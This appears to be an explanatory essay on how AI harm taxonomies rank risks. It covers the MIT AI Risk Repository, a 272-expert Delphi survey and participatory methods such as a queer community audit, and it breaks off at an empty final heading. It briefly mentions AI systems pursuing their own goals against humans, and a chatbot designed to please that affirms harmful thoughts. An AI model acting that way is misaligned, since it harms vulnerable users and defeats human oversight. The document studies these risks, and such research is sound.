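# Experts, Affected People and the Setting of Priorities in AI Harm Taxonomies

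## How a harm taxonomy turns judgements into priorities

A harm taxonomy is a structured list of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) can hurt people. Each entry names one kind of harm, such as discrimination in automated decisions or AI-assisted fraud, and most taxonomies group their entries under a few broad headings. Developers use a taxonomy to decide what to test for before release and what to fix first. Regulators use one to specify what loose legal terms like "high-risk" cover, and auditors use one to plan inspections.

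Nobody can work on every harm in a taxonomy at once, so someone has to rank them. The ranking depends on judgements of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Experts, the general public and the people who bear the harms often make these judgements differently.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest collection of AI risks identified by researchers is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) took 1,725 risks from 74 published taxonomies and similar frameworks. They sorted 1,506 of these into seven domains and 24 subdomains; the rest were too vague or did not fit the team's definition of a risk. One reason for the project was that the same term can mean different things in different frameworks. In one, "privacy"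 refers to the risk that a model may leak personal data from its training material, while in another it means freedom from government surveillance. A developer who has dealt with the leaks may therefore have done nothing about the surveillance.

The team chose its headings by taking the existing taxonomy that seemed to fit best, sorting the risks into it, and changing it where risks had no place. They started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models (the systems behind chatbots) by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which many researchers know as the DeepMind taxonomy. It had six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Many of the risks that later authors raised did not fit. The most common of these were failures of the AI systems themselves, attacks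 on their security, and races between developers that governments fail to manage. The team added a seventh area for system failures and placed security and governance risks within the other six.

The table lists all 24 subdomains. The percentages come from an earlier edition, for which *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) counted how many of 65 frameworks mentioned each subdomain.

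| Domain | Subdomains, with the share of frameworks that mention each |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); exposure to toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (17%) |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy (59%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (37%) |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information (37%); pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (16%) |
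| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (40%) |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (32%); loss of human agency and autonomy (33%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); inequality and decline in employment quality (41%); economic and cultural devaluation of human effort (35%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (30%); environmental harm (38%) |
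| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values (48%); dangerous capabilities (25%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency or interpretability (33%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (5%) |

In the current edition, the average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains and the most comprehensive covers 20. A company that adopts a single published framework will typically work from about a third of the subdomains.

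The Repository lists risks but does not rank them. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, which they name as a limitation. The percentages cannot serve as a ranking either, because how often the literature mentions a risk is a poor guide to what happens in practice. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier edition of the Repository with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, drawn from news reports, in which AI did harm or failed in practice. Researchers had concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share, but researchers had given them comparatively little space. However, news reports seldom cover some harms, such as a slow loss of autonomy, so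 the comparison does not prove that the researchers had their emphasis wrong.

### Who bears a harm and who judges it

A harm is a setback that has happened to someone's body, money, rights, relationships or state of mind. A risk combines the chance of a harm with how bad it would be. Rao and colleagues adopt a similar distinction from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but note that some writers use the two words interchangeably.

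The person harmed by an AI system may never have used it. Suppose a pupil downloads an ordinary photograph of a classmate from social media, uses an image generator to turn it into a nude, and sends the result round the school. The classmate has never used the generator, so the developer's usual sources of information about its product, such as user surveys and complaint buttons, don't reach her. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its guidance on AI that communities a system may harm "are not always direct users". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise separates the "AI user" from the "affected stakeholder", defined as someone indirectly affected by what an AI system decides or produces, though "indirectly" seems a poor description of how the classmate was harmed.

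"Affected people" here means everyone who bears a harm or is exposed to it, including users. A man who has become dependent on a companion chatbot is both a user and an affected person. An expert is someone researchers consult because of their training or professional work, either on AI or on a kind of harm, so both a machine-learning researcher and a lawyer who handles image abuse cases can qualify. The general public is the whole adult population, which researchers normally survey through a poll. Polls are a poor way to hear from affected people. If one adult in 200 had found a faked nude of themselves online, a sample of 1,000 would include about five such people, too few to noticeably change the average.

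The same person can belong to all of these groups. The capacity in which she is consulted matters, as does whether the question draws on what she has studied or what she has lived through.

### Likelihood times severity

The standard way to rank risks is to multiply:

priority = likelihood × severity

The rule is older than AI, and writers on AI often trace it to ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite the standard for this rule in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) is worded more loosely and contains no formula. Under it, organisations should consider how likely events are and how large their consequences would be, then compare the result with criteria set beforehand. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter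 of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, comes closer to the rule, defining risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Many organisations combine the two on a grid. In an example from VMIA, a public insurer in the Australian state of Victoria, ratings for likelihood and consequence together determine a risk's place on the grid, and so the level of response.

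Changing one severity estimate can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. A developer compares two harms over the coming year by multiplying likelihood by severity, which it scores from 0 to 100. It gives a wave of AI-written scams that empties savings accounts a likelihood of 0.2 and a severity of 40, for a product of 8. It gives faked nudes made with its own image tool a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 5, for a product of 4.5, so the scams rank first. The developer then asks people who have been depicted in such images to rate the severity, and they put it at 10. With that rating, the product for the faked nudes is 9 and they rank first, although neither likelihood estimate has changed.

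### Where judgement enters

People make four judgements when they use the formula. They choose which harms to include, assess each of the two factors, and decide what to do with the result.

A harm has to be listed in a taxonomy before anyone can rate it. The 74 source documents largely determined which harms the Repository lists. The team left out documents that covered only one sector or one category of risk, as well as those in languages other than English, which it lacked the resources to find and translate. It takes suggestions from experts and through a public form, but it considers only documents, so a victim's experience is included only once somebody has written it into a framework.

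Governments can also influence which harms get a row. According to a notice on the web page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The instruction would therefore change little on misinformation, but it is a clear case of an administration deciding which harms belong in official guidance.

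The row a harm is placed in also matters. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* places the creation of "humiliating or sexual imagery" under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, next to plagiarism and impersonation for money. The harms in this subdomain all involve a perpetrator who uses AI to gain an advantage over someone else, but their victims have little in common. A rater who gives the subdomain one score has to average a forged essay with a sexual humiliation, and a reader cannot tell from the score which the rater had in mind.

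A harm with no row receives no likelihood or severity score, so a developer who divides a testing budget in proportion to the scores will give it nothing. A score of zero would have the same practical effect, but it would show that someone had assessed the harm. Only 7% of the frameworks in the current Repository mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and a company that relies on one of the other frameworks cannot rank those risks. NIST warns that a failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

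Likelihood is mainly a question of fact. With good enough records, one can check whether faked nudes circulated at a given school this year and whose estimate was closer. But likelihood depends on the population and period, and raters need to know both or they will answer different questions. The harm is practically certain to occur somewhere in the world, may be rare for an adult picked at random, and may be quite likely for a pupil at a school where the app is going round. For harms that have never happened, there are no records to count, though people who disagree about their likelihood are still disagreeing about what will happen. ISO allows both subjective and objective estimates of likelihood, and cautions that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences would be severe.

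Judging how severe a harm is involves both facts and values. Records can show how much money a scam took and how many weeks the girl in the picture stayed away from school, and she knows better than any specialist what those weeks were like. But no record can settle how large a financial loss would be as bad as her humiliation, and a single ranking needs some answer because it puts both harms on one scale. Saeri and colleagues used a scale on which more than a million deaths and more than USD 100 billion in financial loss both count as catastrophic, and they acknowledge that the levels might not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

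The numbers assigned to the severity levels can decide a ranking by themselves. When a harm may turn out mild, serious or catastrophic, the analyst multiplies the probability of each level by its severity and adds up the products. With probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and severities of 1, 10 and 1,000, the total is 0.7 + 2.5 + 50 = 53.2, nearly all of it from the catastrophic level. Someone who sets the top severity at 100 instead gets 8.2 from the same forecast. ISO openly treats this choice as a matter of values, saying that an organisation's criteria should reflect its own values and objectives and take account of stakeholders' views. But its definition of a stakeholder includes anyone who can affect a decision as well as anyone affected by it, so a consultation of stakeholders need not include anyone who has suffered the harm.

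Once risks have been scored, an organisation still has to decide how to divide its effort among them. NIST advises giving the highest risks the most urgent attention and the most thorough treatment, because no organisation can eliminate every failure and trying to do so wastes scarce resources. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. It does not specify how much risk is tolerable in less severe cases.

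ISO also tells organisations to weigh the benefits of a measure against its cost and the effort involved. A filter that blocks requests to undress people in photographs may be cheap for the company that runs the image generator, but that company can do little by itself about the concentration of economic power, however high that risk scores. Two firms with identical scores can therefore set quite different budgets, and the risks they accept fall largely on their users and on people like the girl in the picture.

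The answer to any of these four questions can change the final ranking, and the groups one might ask differ in what they know and what they value. Whoever picks the judges therefore partly determines the ranking.

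## Asking experts: the Delphi method

The Delphi method collects a group's judgements without a meeting. When experts rank AI risks by talking in a room until they agree, a confident speaker or a famous professor can sway the others. Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, traces the method to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the early 1950s, and notes that its results are often used in place of empirical evidence where none exists. Many AI risks lack such evidence because the worst outcomes on the lists have never happened.

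### How a Delphi study works

The organisers recruit a panel and then work through four steps:

1. Each panellist answers the same questionnaire alone, usually giving a reason with each rating.
2. The organisers compile the answers and send them back without names, so that everyone sees the spread of ratings and the reasons behind them.
3. Each panellist compares their own rating with the group's, then revises it or leaves it alone.
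4. The organisers repeat the exercise, typically for two or three rounds, and calculate the group's answer from the final ratings.

Because panellists do not know who wrote each comment, status influences them less. Anonymity also lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Exchanging reasons can reveal that two panellists who seem to disagree about a risk have read its definition differently.

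The method has less effect on other biases. A panellist who sees that most of the group chose "severe" may move towards that answer without being persuaded. The organisers also control the feedback. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, notes that organisers can use it to direct the panel's attention to particular answers, such as those far from the middle. And if all the panellists share a mistaken belief, further rounds will probably make them more confident in it. YHEC's *Delphi method* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy, warns that different panels may reach different conclusions.

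### The panel of 272

Saeri and colleagues used the method to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They defined experts as people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" concerning the harms of AI. Each needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions. Of the 272 panelists, 269 had the job experience.

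The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It invited 826 people in these two ways, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or signed up on a public form, and there is no response rate for them. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

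The panellists came from 37 countries, and 68% were men. Among those whose employer is known, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, although a core team of five ran the study.

### Three rounds and 100 points

The first round took place in September 2025. In October the panellists received charts of the group's ratings, the anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments, and could revise their answers. The November round followed the same procedure, and 214 panellists completed all three rounds. The survey form contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

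One panellist first rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to risks from interacting AI systems, but switched to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments, citing the many AI tools that pupils and teachers use and the uneven quality of school IT. Another rated every kind of organisation at least highly vulnerable to false information and kept that rating after seeing that the group disagreed.

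Panellists judged severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. As a result, 163 people could rate lack of transparency but only 34 could rate environmental harm. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A panellist who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance that the risk would cause catastrophic harm by September 2030.

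The team summarised the answers in two ways. One is the average number of points on "catastrophic". The other is mean severity, which numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its points. The two can rank risks differently, as an invented example shows. For AI-designed weapons, a panellist puts 20 points on every level, which gives a mean severity of 3.0. For false information she puts 60 on substantial, 35 on severe and 5 on catastrophic:

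0.60 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.45

False information now ranks as the more severe risk, although she thinks it only a quarter as likely to end in catastrophe.

Each panellist did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately did not say what those efforts would be, and accepts that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

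### The results

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Panellists claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
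| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% | 71 |

The differences in mean severity are tiny, so the order within the table means little. The choice to rank harms by mean severity rather than by chance of catastrophe matters more. The panel gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information, but of the two, only false information is in the top five.

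Two of the entries also overlap. The weapons category covers the deliberate use of AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own behaviour. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The team did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the same event could count under several headings, so these figures can't be added up or taken to show that some catastrophe is nearly certain.

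With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities fell furthest, each by about ten percentage points. The panel may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, but risks that start high also have further to fall, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The figure for environmental harm is especially uncertain because so few people rated it.

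### Averages of belief

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average of the panellists' estimates, not a rate calculated from past disasters. The interval beside it indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not account for errors that such experts might share. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, and the team did not select them for their forecasting accuracy.

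An average also doesn't show how opinion is distributed. The average for "catastrophic" would be 20% if every panellist put 20 of their 100 points there, but also if a fifth of them put all 100 there and the rest put none. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presented the average as a share of experts in its headline, which continued "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". Even the project's chart page, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", though panellists spread points across the levels and did not have to choose one.

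The figures show which AI risks the experts consider worth attention now. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article from MIT's business school, co-author Peter Slattery explains that the team is not saying these risks will definitely happen.

The panel also did not reach a consensus on these figures. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* distinguishes how far people agree with a statement from how far they agree with each other. Saeri and colleagues tested for agreement between panellists only in the parts of the survey about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, which used five-point scales. They declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% were exactly on it, though a supplement to the paper gives the second threshold as 50%. They set no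 such rule for severity, because those answers were spreads of probability, and they report that panellists differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic".

The team nevertheless argues, citing dam safety guidelines, that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". In a footnote, however, the team describes the 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold". The comparison with dams works only if the averages are roughly accurate as probabilities and the panel meant something like what a dam engineer would mean by "catastrophe".

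### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, and an outcome counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one of them. A catastrophe can therefore be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned only further down that financial losses could also qualify. A panellist who expected huge financial losses and no deaths could have put as many points on "catastrophic" as one who expected mass deaths.

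Three of the ten areas show how the levels line up:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
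| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Read literally, the scale assigns a monetary value to a life, and that value is lower at the "catastrophic" level than at the "severe" level. "Severe" begins at about 100 casualties or $100 million, or $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Financial losses therefore count for more, relative to deaths, at the catastrophic level than at the severe level.

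The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team tested the scale with six experts and found that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. It raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between the two.

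Panellists also disagreed about which losses to count. One pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. In another comment, a panellist put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and said that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed it. By that measure, five more years of losses like these would amount to a catastrophe. Someone else may have pictured a sudden disaster, and the published average combines estimates based on both interpretations.

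The scale has a similar problem at the bottom, because one death anywhere in the world is enough to make a harm "substantial". Several panellists gave no points to the lowest levels because a death or a large enough loss had already occurred. One did so for competitive dynamics, citing a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot and arguing that pressure to keep users engaged was partly to blame. This low threshold probably helps explain why so many risks scored near the middle of the scale.

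Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some panellists concentrated on money because it is easy to count, and that attacks are easier to picture at each level than gradual social change. They write that small changes to the scale could push individual risks above or below 10%, and they propose a separate Delphi study to agree on better levels.

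The clearest failure concerned the welfare of AI systems, which none of the ten areas covers. The team told panellists to adapt the human rights column, but many found this difficult. The team left the risk out of its main charts and warned readers that the low ratings do not mean the risk is unimportant.

### Why overreliance ranked 8th and 20th

After the detailed ratings, all 272 panellists saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralization with 24%. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 8th, compared with 20th by mean severity.

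Different people produced the two rankings. Only the 111 panellists who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, but every panellist could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, perhaps because of news coverage. They also suggest that panellists cared about something the severity scale does not fully capture.

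The scale partly supports the second explanation. Its ten areas are physical harm, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democracy and privacy. According to a supplement, the team wanted a scale that could also cover psychological harm, but there is no column for it. If a man becomes dependent on a companion chatbot and stops seeing his friends, the harm fits none of the columns well. The scale would cover his case if he killed himself or lost enough money. One panellist worried that overreliance "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse. Another, rating its severity, cited lawyers who had filed court documents containing cases invented by AI, and put the possible cost at $10,000 for a single case. That cost is much easier to place on the scale than a slow loss of judgement.

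The team has published its data, so it should be possible to test the explanations. If the 111 specialists named overreliance among their top concerns as often as everyone else did, unfamiliarity would not explain the gap, and the missing column would be the more likely cause. Until someone checks, a developer should be wary of using overreliance's 20th-place ranking as a reason to test for it last.

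### Judging other people's vulnerability

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk. It rated AI users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly received a 2. Panellists met the agreement rule for 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

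The panellists assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and little to affected stakeholders. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. That seems right for the classmate in the faked photograph, who has no control over the image generator. But people who cannot fix a problem may still have a view on which problem others should fix first, and the survey did not seek out people who had been harmed to ask for theirs.

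The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the panel as coming from industry, academia, government "and the community". Some panellists have no doubt been harmed by AI, but all of them qualified through their work or research. The panel was also geographically narrow. Of the 211 members whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

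This matters more for some answers than for others. The team defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how much people deal with or depend on AI) and sensitivity (how badly they would be hurt). A researcher in Boston can study how many lenders in Nairobi use AI to assess borrowers, but will find it harder to judge from there what a wrongful refusal does to a family with no other source of credit. The panellists also disagreed about affected people's situation. One doubted that affected people were extremely vulnerable to false information from AI, arguing that they already believe so much misinformation that a little more makes less difference than one might think.

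Recruiting more Africans under the same rules would improve the panel's knowledge of local conditions. But most recruits would still be people who study or regulate AI for a living, and the borrower in Nairobi would not qualify.

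## Asking the people affected: scenarios, community audits and unprompted reports

Expert panels leave out most people who know a harm only from having suffered it. Researchers have tried to reach these people by asking participants to imagine what an AI system could do, bringing community members together to examine one, and reading what people have already posted online. These methods are useful mainly for deciding which harms belong in a taxonomy and for understanding how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it. They are little help in estimating likelihood because they rarely produce a probability.

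### Writing stories about the future

In scenario writing, participants write a short story in which a technology causes harm, and researchers then group the harms by theme. Participants have to decide who does what to whom in a setting they know, which can bring out consequences that a general question about risk would not.

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used the method to study generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) in the news. They recruited 156 residents of the European Union through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third had worked as journalists, copywriters or other content creators, and a third worked in information technology. Each wrote a scenario of about 300 words, set five years in the future in the society where they lived. The main character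 had to belong to the writer's own group, because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves.

The team paid each writer £11, plus a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories. It kept 119 stories after discarding 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two signs of haste or AI authorship, such as a finishing time under 20 minutes.

The harms in these stories fell into ten themes. News consumers, content creators and technology workers all wrote about lost jobs, political disinformation and social division. News consumers wrote far more than the others about well-being, including online harassment, depression and suicide. Content creators concentrated on the quality of journalism, and technology workers raised most of the worries about hacking. In one news consumer's story, victims of a fictional app called PhotoMorph eventually pressed the company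 to require photo identification, so that users could alter only pictures of themselves.

The groups also differed on whether a proposed remedy, a legal duty to label AI-made content, would change the story. Among content creators, 29% thought it would have no effect, compared with 18% of technology workers and 15% of news consumers. These percentages represent only 11, 7 and 5 people, so the gap may be due to chance, but people who have worked in the media may also have a better idea of how readers treat labels.

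Writers can only describe harms they have heard of or can work out for themselves. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that disinformation and job losses came up in every group because the press discusses them so often. Nobody mentioned AI's environmental harms, which many expert frameworks list. The instructions may be part of the reason, since they directed attention to the news. The sample was also narrow. Of the 119 writers, 106 were white and 84 had a degree. Anyone who follows the news is exposed to these harms, so the writers count as affected people in a loose sense, but the team did not select them for having been harmed.

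In a second study, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked 106 people in the United States for stories about personal chatbots. This time the effects could be good or bad, and each writer also explained why they mattered and how they related to the writer's own values. These explanations make the answers more useful for judging severity. A list of themes can show that several people fear dependence on a chatbot, but not whether they object to the lost time, the lost friends or the company's power over them, each of which would need a different severity score.

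### Crowds of reviewers

Crowdsourcing requires less from each participant, so it can cover many more systems. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) drew on ratings of 765 algorithmic tools used by American government bodies. For each tool, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read a brief description, rated how far they agreed that the tool could have negative impacts on society, and explained their rating.

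About a third of all the explanations gave no real reason, and the researchers trained software to remove them. They then grouped the 2,560 remaining explanations about societal impact into 21 topics, such as privacy, bias, health care and financial costs. The average number of topics per tool rose with the number of reviewers:

| Reviewers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics found | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

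Each extra reviewer added fewer new topics than the one before. In a small check on tools with more than five reviews, new topics had largely stopped appearing by the fifth reviewer, except topics about how a tool has its effect, such as through cost or efficiency. Five reviewers therefore seem enough to identify most of the kinds of impact that such a crowd would find.

Some of the topics came from following a chain of consequences. One tool selected factories for safety inspections, and its designers presumably had accidents in mind. Reviewers pointed out that if the tool led to unnecessary factory closures, workers could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer.

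The totals in the table overstate the range of harms, however. Three of the 21 topics record only whether a reviewer thought the tool good, bad or neutral, and with three reviewers these make up about two of the 6.5 topics found. Only 20% of the tools still had all five explanations after the filtering. New topics may also stop appearing only because reviewers with similar knowledge have run out of things to say. Barnett and Diakopoulos compared their topics with an established list of ethical concerns about algorithms and found that the crowd had missed opaque decisions, large-scale social change and accountability. The researchers had not asked about accountability, and an opaque decision process is hard to spot from a brief description.

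These are early studies. The reviewers wrote between 2019 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the news stories date from the summer of 2023. Many participants today could describe what an AI system has done to them instead of imagining it. Researchers would also find it harder to keep out AI-written answers. In 2023 they blocked pasting and ran the text through a detector, which would probably catch fewer such answers now.

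### A community audit

In a community audit, people exposed to the same kind of harm examine an AI system together. They can build on each other's experience, which scenario writers and crowd workers cannot do because they answer alone. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute audit at EurIPS 2025, a European AI conference. Queer in AI, a community organisation, ran it with 16 queer attendees.

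The organisers needed a way of sorting harms that people could use without knowing how a model works. They chose the 4Cs, which Sonia Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova had devised in 2021 to classify online risks to children. The framework sorts harms by the relationship between a person and a system:

| Category | What it covers | Example of a harm to queer people |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the system produces, labels, flags or promotes | A chatbot treats a user's sexuality as an illness |
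| Conduct | What the system enables people to do, or makes normal | A company uses someone's account of coming out to target adverts at them |
| Contact | Connections the system makes or cuts off | A recommendation algorithm outs a user to people they know |
| Contract | The terms on which people use the system or work for it | A mental health app has a privacy policy that its users cannot follow |

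Pranav and colleagues place non-consensual deepfakes under conduct because the system enables one person to mistreat another. A reader would probably find the classmate's case sooner there than under the MIT Repository's fraud heading.

Four groups each received one imaginary system: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot funded by personalised adverts, a filter that removes sexually explicit images, or a data-labelling operation whose workers read hateful material so a model can learn to reject it. Each group spent 30 minutes listing harms under the 4Cs and tracing them to a stage in the system's life (defining the problem, collecting data, building the model, releasing it or evaluating it). The worksheet had questions for each stage, such as who had decided that the problem needed solving.

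The chatbot group worried that therapists' transcripts would carry over old views of queerness as a disorder, and that a chatbot built to please would agree with harmful thoughts that a good therapist would challenge. But it recognised that for someone who could not safely see a therapist, access to the chatbot might outweigh these harms. The advertising group gave the example of a user who mentions a gambling problem and is then shown casino promotions. The labelling group noted that queer workers in countries that criminalise them cannot explain their distress to an employer without putting themselves in danger.

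All four groups traced harms to the first two stages, before anyone had built a model. Tests of a finished model can miss these harms. For example, a developer can check a chatbot for insulting answers, but that check will not reveal that the company planned from the start to sell adverts based on users' confessions.

The four matching results are weaker evidence for this pattern than they appear. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar findings. The scenarios also contained some of the answers. The image-filtering scenario described a system that disproportionately targeted queer creators, and the data-labelling scenario mentioned psychological harm and low pay. The organisers, who present the work as a proof of concept, did not run a technical audit of the same systems, so they cannot show that participants found anything such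 an audit would miss.

### A taxonomy written by volunteers

In 2023, AIAAIC, an independent project that keeps a public record of more than 1,500 AI incidents and controversies, issued an open call for volunteers, and over 25 people responded. The volunteers wrote the harm categories themselves, whereas participants in the audit sorted harms into categories chosen by others. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents the result.

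The volunteers met at least once a fortnight. They decided by rough consensus, a practice from internet standard-setting in which a group must deal with objections but does not need everyone to agree. They surveyed about 50 users of the incident record, consulted existing taxonomies and human rights charters, and sent a draft to outside specialists. Then, between February and April 2024, they tested the draft themselves by applying over 1,000 labels to 39 incidents. They looked for cases where they had chosen different labels and rewrote the definitions that had caused the disagreement.

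The finished taxonomy has 69 specific harms in nine groups: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The headings name what people lose, whereas many of the MIT headings name a cause, such as malicious actors or competition between developers. One incident can receive several labels. The faked photograph could count as harassment, objectification, loss of dignity, loss of privacy and trauma, and a rater could score each separately.

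The psychological group, which includes addiction, isolation and over-reliance, covers harms that the Delphi panel's severity scale left out. The man dependent on a companion chatbot fits at least two of these labels.

Abercrombie and colleagues had not yet tested the taxonomy on people outside the working group. After months of discussing the same definitions, the volunteers might agree on a label that would puzzle a newcomer. That would be a serious problem because the taxonomy is meant to help the public report harms.

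### Who takes part and who keeps control

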